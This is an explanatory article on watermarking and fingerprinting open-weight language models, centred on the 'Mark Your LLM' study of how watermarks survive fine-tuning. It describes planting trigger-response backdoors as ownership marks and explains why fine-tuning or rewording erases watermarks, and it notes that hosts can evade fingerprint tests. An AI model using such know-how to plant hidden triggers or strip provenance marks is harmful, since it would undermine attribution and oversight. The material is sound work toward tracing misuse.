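# Watermarking open-weight language models to trace misuse after fine-tuning: the "Mark Your LLM" study

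## How a published model can carry a watermark, and what the study tested

A language model watermark is a hidden pattern in the model's text, or in how it answers particular inputs, that someone with a secret key can detect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add the pattern while the model writes. Open-weight models are harder to mark because their developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone can download, run and change the model. A common change is fine-tuning, which here means any further training of a released model. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, cite almost 200,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face as a sign of how often people publish edited versions.

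In *Mark Your LLM* (2025), Yijie Xu, Aiwei Liu, Xuming Hu, Lijie Wen and Hui Xiong tested whether a watermark in a model's published weights still works after fine-tuning. They presented the work at a workshop on watermarking for generative AI at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, rather than at the main conference.

"Mark Your LLM" considers two kinds of misuse. In the first, someone takes an open-weight model, perhaps fine-tunes it, and sells access to it as their own product, in breach of the licence. In the second, someone uses the model to write harmful or illegal text, such as disinformation, and spreads it. Detecting the first kind requires an ownership test, which checks whether a suspect service runs the released model or a descendant of it. The investigator can send the service many prompts and pool the answers, so a faint signal in each answer may be enough. Detecting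 the second kind requires text tracing, which checks whether a given text came from the model or a fine-tuned version of it. The investigator then usually has only the text, without the prompt that produced it. A watermark can therefore be strong enough for the ownership test but too weak for text tracing.

### Why the usual watermark fails once the weights are public

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. A short piece of ordinary code, the decoder, then picks the next token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities.

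Most text watermarks act at this last stage. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the one he designed at OpenAI in 2022 as "a sort of wrapper over the neural net". The wrapper leaves the network unchanged. This is convenient for a company that serves its model from its own machines, because the company also runs the wrapper.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights also controls the software that generates the text, and can leave the watermark out. For example, Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains that developers using the Transformers software library apply Google's SynthID watermark through a "logits processor", an add-on that works during generation. A user can get unmarked text simply by not loading the add-on. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, note that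 some users will leave the watermark out by accident, because their software doesn't switch it on or doesn't offer it.

Aaronson asked on the podcast AXRP (2023) whether a developer could share a model's weights with an embedded watermark that nobody could remove "without basically retraining the whole model from scratch". Xu and colleagues examine a more modest version, a watermark that survives what ordinary users do to a model.

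### The green-list watermark

Both text watermarks in the study began as generation-time watermarks, and how they work explains much of what happens to them later. The better known is the green-list scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). With the settings Xu and colleagues chose, it works as follows.

1. Feed the token just written, together with the secret key, into a hash function. The result looks like a random number but is always the same for the same input.
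2. Use that number to shuffle the vocabulary, and mark a quarter of it green. The rest is red.
3. Add 2 to the logit of every green token.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities, pick the next token as usual, and start again with a new green list.

γ denotes the green share, a quarter, and δ denotes the boost of 2. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², about 7.4. When many tokens are about equally likely, this raises the chance of a green token from 25% to about 71%. The boost has little effect when one token is nearly certain to come next. For example, a red token with a probability of 99% keeps about 93% even if every alternative is green. The scheme therefore leaves obvious words mostly unchanged, but text with few real choices, such as a routine line of code or a famous quotation, carries hardly any watermark.

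Detection does not need the model. Anyone with the key can go through a text, rebuild the green list at each position and count how many tokens are green. If the writer knew nothing of the lists, about a quarter should be. The test statistic measures how far the count lies above that expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens. For a text of 200 tokens, the expected green count is 0.25 × 200 = 50, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), about 6.1. If the detector counts 88 green tokens, z is (88 − 50) / 6.1, about 6.2. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no watermark, is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ using the normal approximation behind the formula. Only 44% of the tokens in this example are green, far below the 71% ceiling, so a diluted watermark can still be clearly detectable in about 200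 tokens.

The number of green tokens needed for a detection depends on the threshold. Xu and colleagues count any p-value below 0.05 as a detection, which takes 61 green tokens out of 200. At that threshold, the detector wrongly flags one unmarked text in twenty. This error rate is tolerable when an investigator pools hundreds of answers from one service, but much less so when the investigator is trying to determine who wrote a single text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z above 4 in their examples, which takes 75 green tokens out of 200 and wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

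### Aaronson's rule

Aaronson's scheme changes how the decoder picks tokens without changing the model's probabilities. A keyed function uses the preceding few tokens to assign each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. The decoder picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. For example, a token with p = 0.5 and r = 0.6 scores 0.6², or 0.36, and one with p = 0.1 and r = 0.9 scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the decoder picks the first. An unlikely token has little chance of being picked unless its r is very close to 1.

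To someone without the key, the r values look random, and each token is chosen with probability exactly p. This is because −ln r / p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is the one whose event comes first, and the probability that an event comes first is proportional to its rate. Someone with the key can see that the chosen tokens have unusually high r values. The detector adds up ln(1/(1 − r)) over the text. Each token in unmarked text contributes 1 on average, so 200 tokens give about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. Marked text scores well above that.

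Aaronson told AXRP that the scheme involves no loss of quality at all, which is true of a single draw. But with a fixed key, the same few preceding tokens and the same probabilities always lead to the same choice, so a model can fall into loops. Gu and colleagues measured this repetition in Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. When each choice depended on the previous two tokens, 34% of the three-token sequences in a text were repeats, compared with 3% without a watermark. Looking back further removes most of this repetition, and Aaronson's prototype looked back four tokens. OpenAI never deployed the scheme, as Aaronson recounts in *Theory and AI Alignment*, though Google DeepMind uses something very similar in its Gemini models.

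### Training the pattern into the weights

A model can produce the pattern without the wrapper if it is trained to do so. Gu and colleagues introduced the training method that Xu and colleagues use in a 2024 ICLR paper and called it watermark distillation. One copy of the model, the teacher, generates text with the wrapper on. A second copy, the student, learns to write like the teacher without the wrapper.

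Watermark distillation comes in two forms. In the sampling form, the teacher generates watermarked text and the student trains on it by ordinary next-token prediction. Gu and colleagues used 640,000 passages of 256 tokens each. After a given token, the green continuations appear more often than in normal text, and the student learns to reproduce this bias. This method requires only the teacher's text, so the two models can have different vocabularies, but generating so much text is slow.

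In the logit form, teacher and student read the same passage, and at every position the training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's watermarked ones. The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives token i the probability q(i) and the student gives it p(i), then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(i) × ln(q(i) / p(i))

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only when the two agree everywhere. In the open-ended case above, where the teacher favours green at 71% and the untrained student at 25%, the divergence starts at about 0.47, and training works it down. The passages can be ordinary human text, since the student learns from the teacher's probabilities and never from the actual next word. The two models do have to share a vocabulary.

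Gu and colleagues tested the result on 5,000 completions of 200 tokens each, before any further fine-tuning. Their settings for both the green list and Aaronson's rule included those Xu and colleagues later adopted.

| Median p-value | Wrapper on | Logit form | Sampling form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, one token back | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, two tokens back | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
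| Aaronson, two tokens back | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aaronson, four tokens back | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Distillation removes much of the watermark signal, but plenty remains in the first and third rows. The other two rows show its main limit, which is that the student has far more to learn when the watermark depends on more preceding tokens. If the green list depends on one preceding token, the student must learn one list for each token in the vocabulary, or 32,000 lists for Llama 2. With two preceding tokens, there are about a billion. With four, the setting in Aaronson's prototype, the student's text scores close to 0.5, the value for unmarked text. Longer training helps. Five times as many steps, on more data, reduced the green-list figure in the logit form from 0.1 to 0.012. Still, a developer who wants a strong distilled watermark more or less has to use short look-backs,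 which make the text repetitive under Aaronson's rule.

Watermarking also makes the text less fluent. Fluency is measured here by perplexity, which is lower when a larger model predicts the text better. Gu and colleagues report a perplexity of 11.8 for the unmarked model, 16.5 with the one-token green-list wrapper on, 17.6 for the logit form of distillation and 19.2 for the sampling form. Most of the increase comes from the watermark itself, and distillation adds the rest.

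In return, detection no longer depends on a particular decoder. Gu and colleagues ran the distilled models with several standard decoding settings and found low p-values in all of them. When the decoder always took the most likely token, the median p-value for the one-token green list in the logit form improved to 10⁻¹².

Distillation is the most widely used way to train a watermark into a model, according to Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. Other methods edit the weights directly, without training. GaussMark, which Gloaguen and colleagues describe, adds random noise to a chosen part of the network, but its detector must run the model on every text it checks.

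### What Xu and colleagues did

A user who can't remove the watermark by changing the decoder can still change the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues call a watermark's resistance to such changes *durability*, to distinguish it from resistance to text edits. Gu and colleagues had already found that distilled watermarks weaken with further training on ordinary text, but they had tried only that kind of training. Xu and colleagues set out to test the changes users commonly make to the weights.

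"Mark Your LLM" used two Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which have roughly 7 and 8 billion weights. It distilled the green-list watermark and Aaronson's into each model, in both the sampling and the logit form, for a total of four distilled watermarks per model. For the ownership test, it also planted a trigger watermark, which makes the model give a preset reply to a secret input. It then fine-tuned the marked models in four ways.

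| Fine-tuning | Data | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | C4, a collection of web text (1 million samples) | Trains the model to predict the next token of general text, as in its original training |
| Instruction tuning | Alpaca (about 52,000 examples) | Trains the model on requests paired with good answers |
| Instruction tuning, then DPO | Alpaca, then HH-RLHF (about 169,000 human preference records) | Direct preference optimization shifts probability towards the answer that people preferred in each pair |
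| Instruction tuning, then RLHF | Alpaca, then HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a second model to score answers as people would, then trains the language model to earn high scores |

"Mark Your LLM" ran each of these twice, once with full training, which updates every weight, and once with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction AB, where A and B are two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + AB. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, an A and B of width 8 hold about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Training with LoRA costs far less, so many people use it to adapt open-weight models. It also leaves the watermarked weights unchanged beneath the correction.

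The choice of data calls for some caution, because the study fine-tuned several of the watermarked models on the same kind of text it had used to embed their watermarks. It used C4 for continued pre-training and also to embed the sampling-form watermarks and one version of the trigger watermark. It used Alpaca for instruction tuning and to embed the other version of the trigger. This is plausibly a hard case for a distilled watermark, since the student learns unmarked continuations from raw web text in the same contexts where it had learned marked ones. Fine-tuning on medical notes or Python code might disturb the watermark less, or in other ways, but the English-language runs don't show which.

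The study also leaves out some common changes to weights. In a paper at the same workshop, Gloaguen and colleagues list three besides fine-tuning: storing the weights at lower precision, setting some of them to zero, and merging two models by combining their weights. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face.

Both Llama models are now old and small. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). That is 350 times the size of Llama-3-8B. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that by November a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the largest open model. Research on watermarks in weights has not moved to models this large. Scharff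 and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, and Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, ran theirs on Llama-3-8B and two smaller models. It is not known whether a watermark is more durable in a much larger network. Most users can't train all the weights of a model with trillions of them, so the LoRA results are probably the better guide for models of that size.

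## Showing that a service runs a copied model

The trigger watermark is the easier of the study's two kinds of watermark to test for. Xu and colleagues trained their models to answer "I am llama" when a prompt contains the string "@@@". For the pre-training version, they mixed C4 web text with passages in which the reply follows the trigger, and trained the model on the mixture by next-token prediction. For the instruction-tuning version, they added examples to the Alpaca dataset that pair requests containing the trigger with answers containing the reply. The model's answers to other prompts carry no mark, so a trigger can help show who owns a model but can't be used to trace text. To test a suspect service, an investigator sends it a batch of prompts containing "@@@" and counts how often the reply comes back.

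The table compares how well the pre-training version and the green-list watermark distilled in the logit form held up. The trigger columns give the share of prompts that produced the reply. The green-list columns give the accuracy of a different test, on which guessing would score 50%.

| Fine-tuning | Trigger, Llama-2 | Trigger, Llama-3 | Green list, Llama-2 | Green list, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
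| None | 33.0% | 82.5% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Continued pre-training, full | 18.0% | 33.5% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Continued pre-training, LoRA | 22.0% | 42.5% | 68.5% | 71.3% |
| Instruction tuning, full | 33.5% | 75.5% | 89.9% | 84.9% |
| Instruction tuning, LoRA | 32.5% | 78.5% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| Instruction tuning + DPO, full | 30.5% | 74.0% | 85.2% | 80.1% |
| Instruction tuning + DPO, LoRA | 31.5% | 77.0% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
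| Instruction tuning + RLHF, full | 33.0% | 75.5% | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Instruction tuning + RLHF, LoRA | 32.5% | 80.5% | 90.5% | 88.7% |

Even before fine-tuning, the trigger works only a third of the time on Llama-2. Continued pre-training roughly halves that reply rate and reduces Llama-3's even more, but the p-value levels off as the training goes on. The other kinds of fine-tuning lower the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points on Llama-2 and 8.5 on Llama-3. One plausible reason is that "@@@" rarely occurs in ordinary text, so further training seldom changes what the model learned about it. The instruction-tuning version starts at 34.0% on Llama-2 and 83.5% on Llama-3 and holds up about as well, but Xu and colleagues did not test it after continued pre-training.

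### How strong the evidence from a trigger is

A reply rate of 18% is still overwhelming evidence if unmarked models almost never give the reply. Let p₀ be the probability that an unmarked model gives it by chance. If N prompts draw t replies, the p-value is the binomial probability of at least that many:

P(X ≥ t) = Σ C(N, k) × p₀ᵏ × (1 − p₀)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to N

Xu and colleagues do not give N and say only that p₀ is below 0.01. Their Llama-2 figures fit 200 prompts and p₀ = 0.0001. These values are a reconstruction, but the reply rates in the table support it because they are all multiples of 0.5%, or one reply in 200. After full continued pre-training, the reply rate is 18%, which is 36 replies to 200 prompts. There are about 6 × 10³⁹ ways to choose 36 prompts out of 200, and the probability of a chance reply to all 36 is 0.0001³⁶, or 10⁻¹⁴⁴. Multiplying the two gives about 6 ×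 10⁻¹⁰⁵, the p-value in the paper.

With that many replies, the choice of p₀ hardly matters, since the p-value would still be about 10⁻³³ at p₀ = 0.01. It matters a good deal when the investigator can send only a few prompts. Two such replies to ten prompts give a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ at p₀ = 0.0001, but about 4 × 10⁻³ at p₀ = 0.01, which is nearly 10,000 times larger.

Xu and colleagues assume a value for p₀ and don't report how often unmarked models give the reply. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is no higher than 0.0001 would take about 30,000 prompts to unmarked models without a single false reply. The wording of the reply makes this check more important, because a model trained on Llama's conversations might say "I am llama" unprompted.

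The trigger seems to do little harm to the model's accuracy. Across five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the pre-training version lowered average accuracy from 66.1% to 65.6% on Llama-2 and from 72.9% to 72.0% on Llama-3. The instruction-tuning version raised it to 66.8% and 74.6%, respectively. The trigger itself is unlikely to have caused this gain, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the instruction tuning may be responsible. To isolate the trigger's effect, they would have had to train an unmarked model on the same Alpaca data. Likewise, the pre-training version's small losses may come from the extra web text rather than the trigger.

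### Keeping the trigger secret

Xu and colleagues concede that anyone who learns the trigger can easily remove it. An owner who proves a claim in public, for example in court, may therefore be unable to use the same trigger again. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) assume the worst case, that a trigger becomes public and useless after one test. They therefore planted 24,576 secret prompts as triggers, each with its own reply, in Llama-3.1-8B without significantly reducing the model's quality.

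Their design also supplies what the "@@@" test lacks, a limit on chance matches that holds for any unmarked model. The prompts look like ordinary questions. For each one, the owner secretly picks the reply at random from three tokens that the original model considers plausible but uncommon. A model that never learned the secret matches at most a third of the replies on average. If M prompts draw m matches, and m is above a third of M, the probability of a false accusation is at most

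exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

With 60 matches out of 100, the limit is about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

Someone could also falsely claim a model they had no part in making by querying it, noticing an odd reply, and presenting the query and reply as their own trigger. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the owner register a hash of the secret with a trusted timestamping service before release. The hash fixes the secret without revealing it. The same precaution would work for "@@@".

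Other planted triggers have proved less durable than the one in "Mark Your LLM". In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) tested two such schemes, known as fingerprints: one with eight prompts made of random strings, and one from Nasery and colleagues with up to 1,024 prompts. Gloaguen's team fine-tuned three models on three datasets, with full training and with LoRA, and repeated each ownership test five times. Each scheme passed all five repeats in only one of the 18 cases. The "@@@" trigger may have lasted better because Xu and colleagues planted it during a much larger training run, or because their test needed only a few of many prompts to produce the planted reply, but nobody has compared the schemes under the same conditions.

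Results also vary between evaluations. Hong and colleagues found that the second scheme still had a success rate above 80% on Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning on each of three datasets, but only about 10% on Qwen3-8B even before fine-tuning. They may disagree with Gloaguen and colleagues partly because the two teams count success differently, since a test that needs a minimum number of matches can fail even when many individual replies still match. Merging weakened these schemes more than fine-tuning did. When Hong and colleagues merged marked models with other fine-tuned models, three of the five earlier schemes they tested never had a success rate above about 4%.

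Their own scheme, SimPrint, succeeded in all 13 kinds of modification on each of three models. It uses an error-correcting code to stretch an eight-byte name to 24 bytes, spreads these over 192 ordinary questions with two possible answers, and edits the model so that about half of its answers change. The owner can still recover the name when up to eight of the 24 bytes are wrong. An unmarked model gives the wrong answer for the code on about half the questions, which makes nearly every byte wrong. This design is more convincing than a single trigger, but the tests only fine-tuned the models on instruction and chat data. They did not include the long training on raw text that did the most damage in Xu and colleagues' study.

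### The ownership test for a distilled watermark

A distilled watermark needs no secret prompt, because it is present in the model's ordinary answers. To test for it, Xu and colleagues collect equal numbers of texts from the suspect model and from human writers. They run the watermark detector on each text and attribute to the model every text with a p-value below 0.05. If the model has no watermark, the detector should get about half of the attributions right. The study sets a higher bar and asks whether accuracy is significantly above 55%:

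z = (accuracy − 0.55) / √(0.55 × 0.45 / N)

The p-values in the paper are consistent with N = 4,000. The green-list watermark on Llama-2 starts at 98.0% accuracy, which gives a z-score of about 55. Full continued pre-training reduces accuracy to 53.4%, for which the paper reports a p-value of 1.

This p-value means only that accuracy fell below the 55% bar, so the watermark could still be present. With 4,000 texts, 53.4% is about four standard errors above 50%, which chance alone would produce roughly once in 100,000 tries. If the detector flags 5% of the human texts, as its threshold implies, it must be flagging about 12% of the model's. Aaronson's watermark fared worse, with accuracy on Llama-2 falling to between 50.3% and 50.4%, which is what one would expect if no watermark were left.

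The margin makes sense, however, because unmarked model text can differ from human text in ways that affect the detector. For example, if a model keeps repeating a phrase that happens to contain many green tokens, the detector counts those tokens each time. With thousands of texts, even a slight bias would produce a tiny p-value and could lead to an accusation against an innocent service. The five-point margin is a rough allowance for this bias. Running the test on unmarked Llama models would show how large the margin needs to be, but the study reports no such comparison.

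The green-list watermark easily passes the threshold after any training lighter than full continued pre-training. Its accuracy on Llama-2 is 68.5% after continued pre-training with LoRA and 89.9% after full instruction tuning. Aaronson's watermark is again weaker, with an accuracy of about 56% to 57% after the same LoRA training, just above the threshold.

The test also discards evidence by reducing each text to a yes or no. An investigator could instead pool the tokens from all the answers and compute one z-score. Suppose that fine-tuning has left a model with 26% green tokens, compared with 25% in unmarked text. A single answer of 200 tokens would give a z of about 0.3, which is almost no evidence, but pooling 1,000 such answers would give a z of about 10. Pooling also increases the risk from systematic bias, so such detectors count each repeated sequence only once.

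### Watermarking a single language

Xu and colleagues also distilled a watermark into a model in several languages and then continued its pre-training in just one. The watermark disappeared in that language but remained detectable, to varying degrees, in the others. Training on all the languages eventually removed it everywhere, but this took much more training. Since the investigator chooses the prompts in an ownership test, the watermark needs to survive in only one language. Xu and colleagues suggest placing it in languages with little available text.

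Gloaguen and colleagues built a watermark along these lines. They distilled a green-list watermark into a model's French output only, and used a second training objective to keep its behaviour in other languages close to the original. Their ownership test pools the answers to 1,000 French prompts, which they estimate would cost about $0.20 at GPT-5 prices. The test succeeded in all 18 fine-tuning cases that defeated most of the planted triggers, and found no watermark in unmarked models. Fine-tuning on French conversations weakened the signal in each answer, but 1,000 answers were still enough to detect it. As with SimPrint, none of these runs involved continued pre-training on a large body of general text, so they do not overturn the result in "Mark Your LLM".

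This durability comes with a loss of quality in the model's French. Gloaguen and colleagues reported little loss, partly because accuracy on a French benchmark barely changed. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model to write stories in French. Benchmark accuracy again fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61, but perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and the score from a language model judge fell from 7.76 to 3.73. They also found that the figure originally reported as perplexity was actually the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions.

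The watermark added 4 to the logits of green tokens, twice the boost Xu and colleagues used. When Hwang and colleagues lowered the boost to 2, perplexity was still more than double that of the unmarked model. At 1, the ownership test became unreliable after changes to the model. They got a better balance between text quality and reliability by boosting a green token only when the original model rated it nearly as highly as its first choice. This leaves fewer marked tokens in each answer, which would make text tracing harder but matters less when the owner can pool many answers.

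Most of these evaluations cover changes that users make for ordinary reasons. Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own watermark in several ways, and the ownership test still succeeded each time. However, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) studied ten recent schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* and found that a host who tries to avoid detection can usually do so while keeping the model useful.

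### Tests that need no planted mark

A developer has to plant a watermark before releasing the weights. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that this excludes every model that is already public. Some tests avoid the problem by using traces from ordinary training.

The most rigorous of these relies on the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, and models memorize late passages slightly better than early ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability the suspect model assigns to a sample of the original training passages, then checks whether it rises with a passage's position in the training order. A model with a separate origin has no connection to that random order, so any correlation must be due to chance, and the p-value is exact without assuming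 a value like p₀.

The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can use many passages. A correlation of 0.01 across a million passages gives a z of about 10. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The test also revealed an error in the documentation of one popular Pythia model, which apparently names the wrong version of the training dataset.

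The order in which a model sees its training data leaves a trace that survives far more training than any run in "Mark Your LLM" used. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of OLMo's first pass through its data after another 544 billion tokens of training, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. They needed 64 million tokens of queries, which would be expensive and conspicuous on a commercial service. The test works best when the service reveals token probabilities, although it can estimate them from ordinary text replies.

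The larger obstacle is that whoever runs the test must know the training order. A developer can run the test privately, but outsiders can check the result only if the developer discloses some of the data. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

The comparison is easier if the suspect has published its weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that computes exact p-values from two sets of weights. It correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models. The test can't be used on a service that keeps its weights private.

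Other methods score how similar two models are but give no exact p-value, and false accusations are a serious concern with them. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. *AttnDiff* (2026) presents a method that compares models' attention, the mechanism by which a network relates tokens to one another. At one threshold, the method identified all 36 descendants of Llama-2-7B in the test with a precision of 0.82, which implies eight false accusations among 33 unrelated models. A stricter threshold eliminated the false accusations.

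*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a method that needs much less access. It collects many one-token answers from a service and compares how often each answer appears. Across 165 models on the platform OpenRouter, it assigned a model to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. It could also be set to verify a particular model with false-match and missed-match rates of 7.3% each. About a hundred short queries were enough to keep both rates below 11%. Such error rates are too high to support an accusation, but the method is good enough to screen many services with few queries and pick out the few that merit a stronger test.

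## Tracing a single text to a fine-tuned model

An investigator who has only a single text can't pool a thousand answers, choose the language or use a secret trigger. A distilled watermark must therefore be strong enough to detect in a few hundred words.

The table gives the p-values that Xu and colleagues report for the green-list watermark after logit-based distillation. It also shows the Llama-2 values as green-token counts for a 200-token text, a length chosen for illustration. Unmarked text of that length would have about 50 green tokens.

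| Fine-tuning | p-value, Llama-2 | Green tokens out of 200, Llama-2 | p-value, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 88 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Continued pre-training, full | 0.3 | 53 | 0.2 |
| Continued pre-training, LoRA | 0.03 | 62 | 0.04 |
| Instruction tuning, full | 0.008 | 65 | 0.007 |
| Instruction tuning, LoRA | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 80 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Instruction tuning + DPO, full | 0.03 | 62 | 0.04 |
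| Instruction tuning + DPO, LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 77 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Instruction tuning + RLHF, full | 0.04 | 61 | 0.02 |
| Instruction tuning + RLHF, LoRA | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 79 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Full continued pre-training reduces the number of green tokens above the chance level from 38 to about three, which is no evidence of a watermark. Full instruction tuning leaves about 15. That passes the study's p-value threshold of 0.05, but Xu and colleagues class p-values between 0.001 and 0.05 as only a possible watermark. Instruction tuning with LoRA leaves about 30.

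The other three distilled watermarks are no more durable under full training. After full continued pre-training, every watermark has a p-value of at least 0.2 on both models, and after full instruction tuning the p-values all fall between 0.004 and 0.03. Xu and colleagues give one p-value per model without saying how they averaged over texts. If it is a median, as in the earlier tests by Gu and colleagues, half of the texts have higher p-values, and so weaker evidence, than the one reported.

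A longer text would make the watermark easier to detect, since the z-score grows with the square root of the length. After full instruction tuning, about 32% of tokens are green, and a text needs roughly 550 tokens to reach a z of 4. After full continued pre-training, it would need about 12,000. Rewriting largely erases the signal even without fine-tuning. When GPT-3.5 reworded texts from the newly marked Llama-2, the p-value rose from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.04.

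### False accusations

Weak evidence is most likely to mislead when an investigator screens many texts. If a platform checks a million human-written texts and accuses the writer of every text with a p-value below 0.001, it will wrongly accuse about 1,000 people. If it also checks 1,000 texts from the watermarked model and the detector catches all of them, about half of the accusations will still be wrong.

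At a threshold of 0.001, the platform would also miss the typical text from the fully instruction-tuned Llama-2. To catch it, the platform would have to raise the threshold to 0.008 and accept about 8,000 false accusations. For the version tuned with LoRA, a threshold of 4 × 10⁻⁷ would be enough, with fewer than one false accusation expected. The investigator usually doesn't know which kind of fine-tuning was used, so they can't choose the threshold to match it.

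False matches become more likely as the number of watermarked models grows. If 100 developers each release one, and an investigator tests a human-written text against all 100 keys at a p-value threshold of 0.001, the chance of at least one false match is nearly 10%. A p-value of 0.008 can still be useful when other evidence has narrowed the possible sources to one or two, but it isn't enough to support an accusation on its own.

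### What the watermark costs in quality

Unlike a trigger, a watermark for text tracing has to be in everything the model writes, so any loss of quality affects every user. The average losses Xu and colleagues discuss don't match their results table, so the figures below come from the table. Accuracy is again the average over the study's five benchmarks, and repetition is the share of repeated three-token sequences.

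| Watermark | Accuracy, Llama-2 / Llama-3 | Perplexity, Llama-2 / Llama-3 | Repetition, Llama-2 / Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% / 72.9% | 6.95 / 5.70 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| Green list, logit form | 65.6% / 70.8% | 8.68 / 7.25 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Green list, sampling form | 65.1% / 70.0% | 10.91 / 9.11 | 0.31 / 0.33 |
| Aaronson, logit form | 64.4% / 70.0% | 8.13 / 7.71 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| Aaronson, sampling form | 63.6% / 69.5% | 11.43 / 11.45 | 0.34 / 0.33 |

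The accuracy losses are modest on average, from 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points, but some are much larger. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the sampling form of the green list lowers Llama-3's score from 65.2% to 57.5%. Perplexity rises by 17% to 35% in the logit form and by more than half in the sampling form, where Aaronson's watermark doubles it on Llama-3.

About a third of the three-token sequences repeat under both watermarks when the student trains on watermarked samples, and few do under either when it learns from the teacher's probabilities. This suggests that the heavy repetition comes from the sampling form, although Xu and colleagues attribute it to Aaronson's watermark. Under Aaronson's rule, the teacher's own text falls into loops and the student copies them. The study doesn't explain the repetition under the green-list watermark, where the teacher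 still picks its tokens at random. When the logit form is possible, these results give a developer little reason to prefer the sampling form, which reduces quality more and is no more durable under full training.

### Why fine-tuning erases the pattern

Nobody has to intend to remove the watermark. Take a point in a text where the marked model gives green tokens a total probability of 71%, as in the open-ended case for the green-list scheme. In ordinary text, green tokens fill that position about 25% of the time. Next-token training raises the logit of the token that actually comes next and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. Averaged over many passages, the push on a token's logit is proportional to

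(how often the token comes next in the data) − (the probability the model gives it)

Summed over the green tokens, this is 0.25 − 0.71 = −0.46. Training keeps lowering the probability of green tokens until the model's green share matches the data's, which removes the watermark.

Xue and colleagues checked this explanation by fine-tuning a marked Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text. The watermark lasted when the new text carried the same watermark, collapsed when the text was ordinary, and weakened sharply when the text was mostly red tokens.

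Fine-tuning acts directly on the model's probabilities only in contexts that occur in the training data. Probabilities in other contexts shift as a side effect, because all contexts share the same weights. The watermark signal should therefore fade first in the domain the user trains on. Gloaguen and colleagues found this pattern in their February 2025 durability tests. After 500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics, their detector still identified 75% of the news texts the model wrote, compared with 35% after the same number of steps on web text. When the mathematics model answered mathematics problems instead, detection fell much further. This makes it harder to trace texts, because someone who tunes a model for mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics.

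### Later tests of durability

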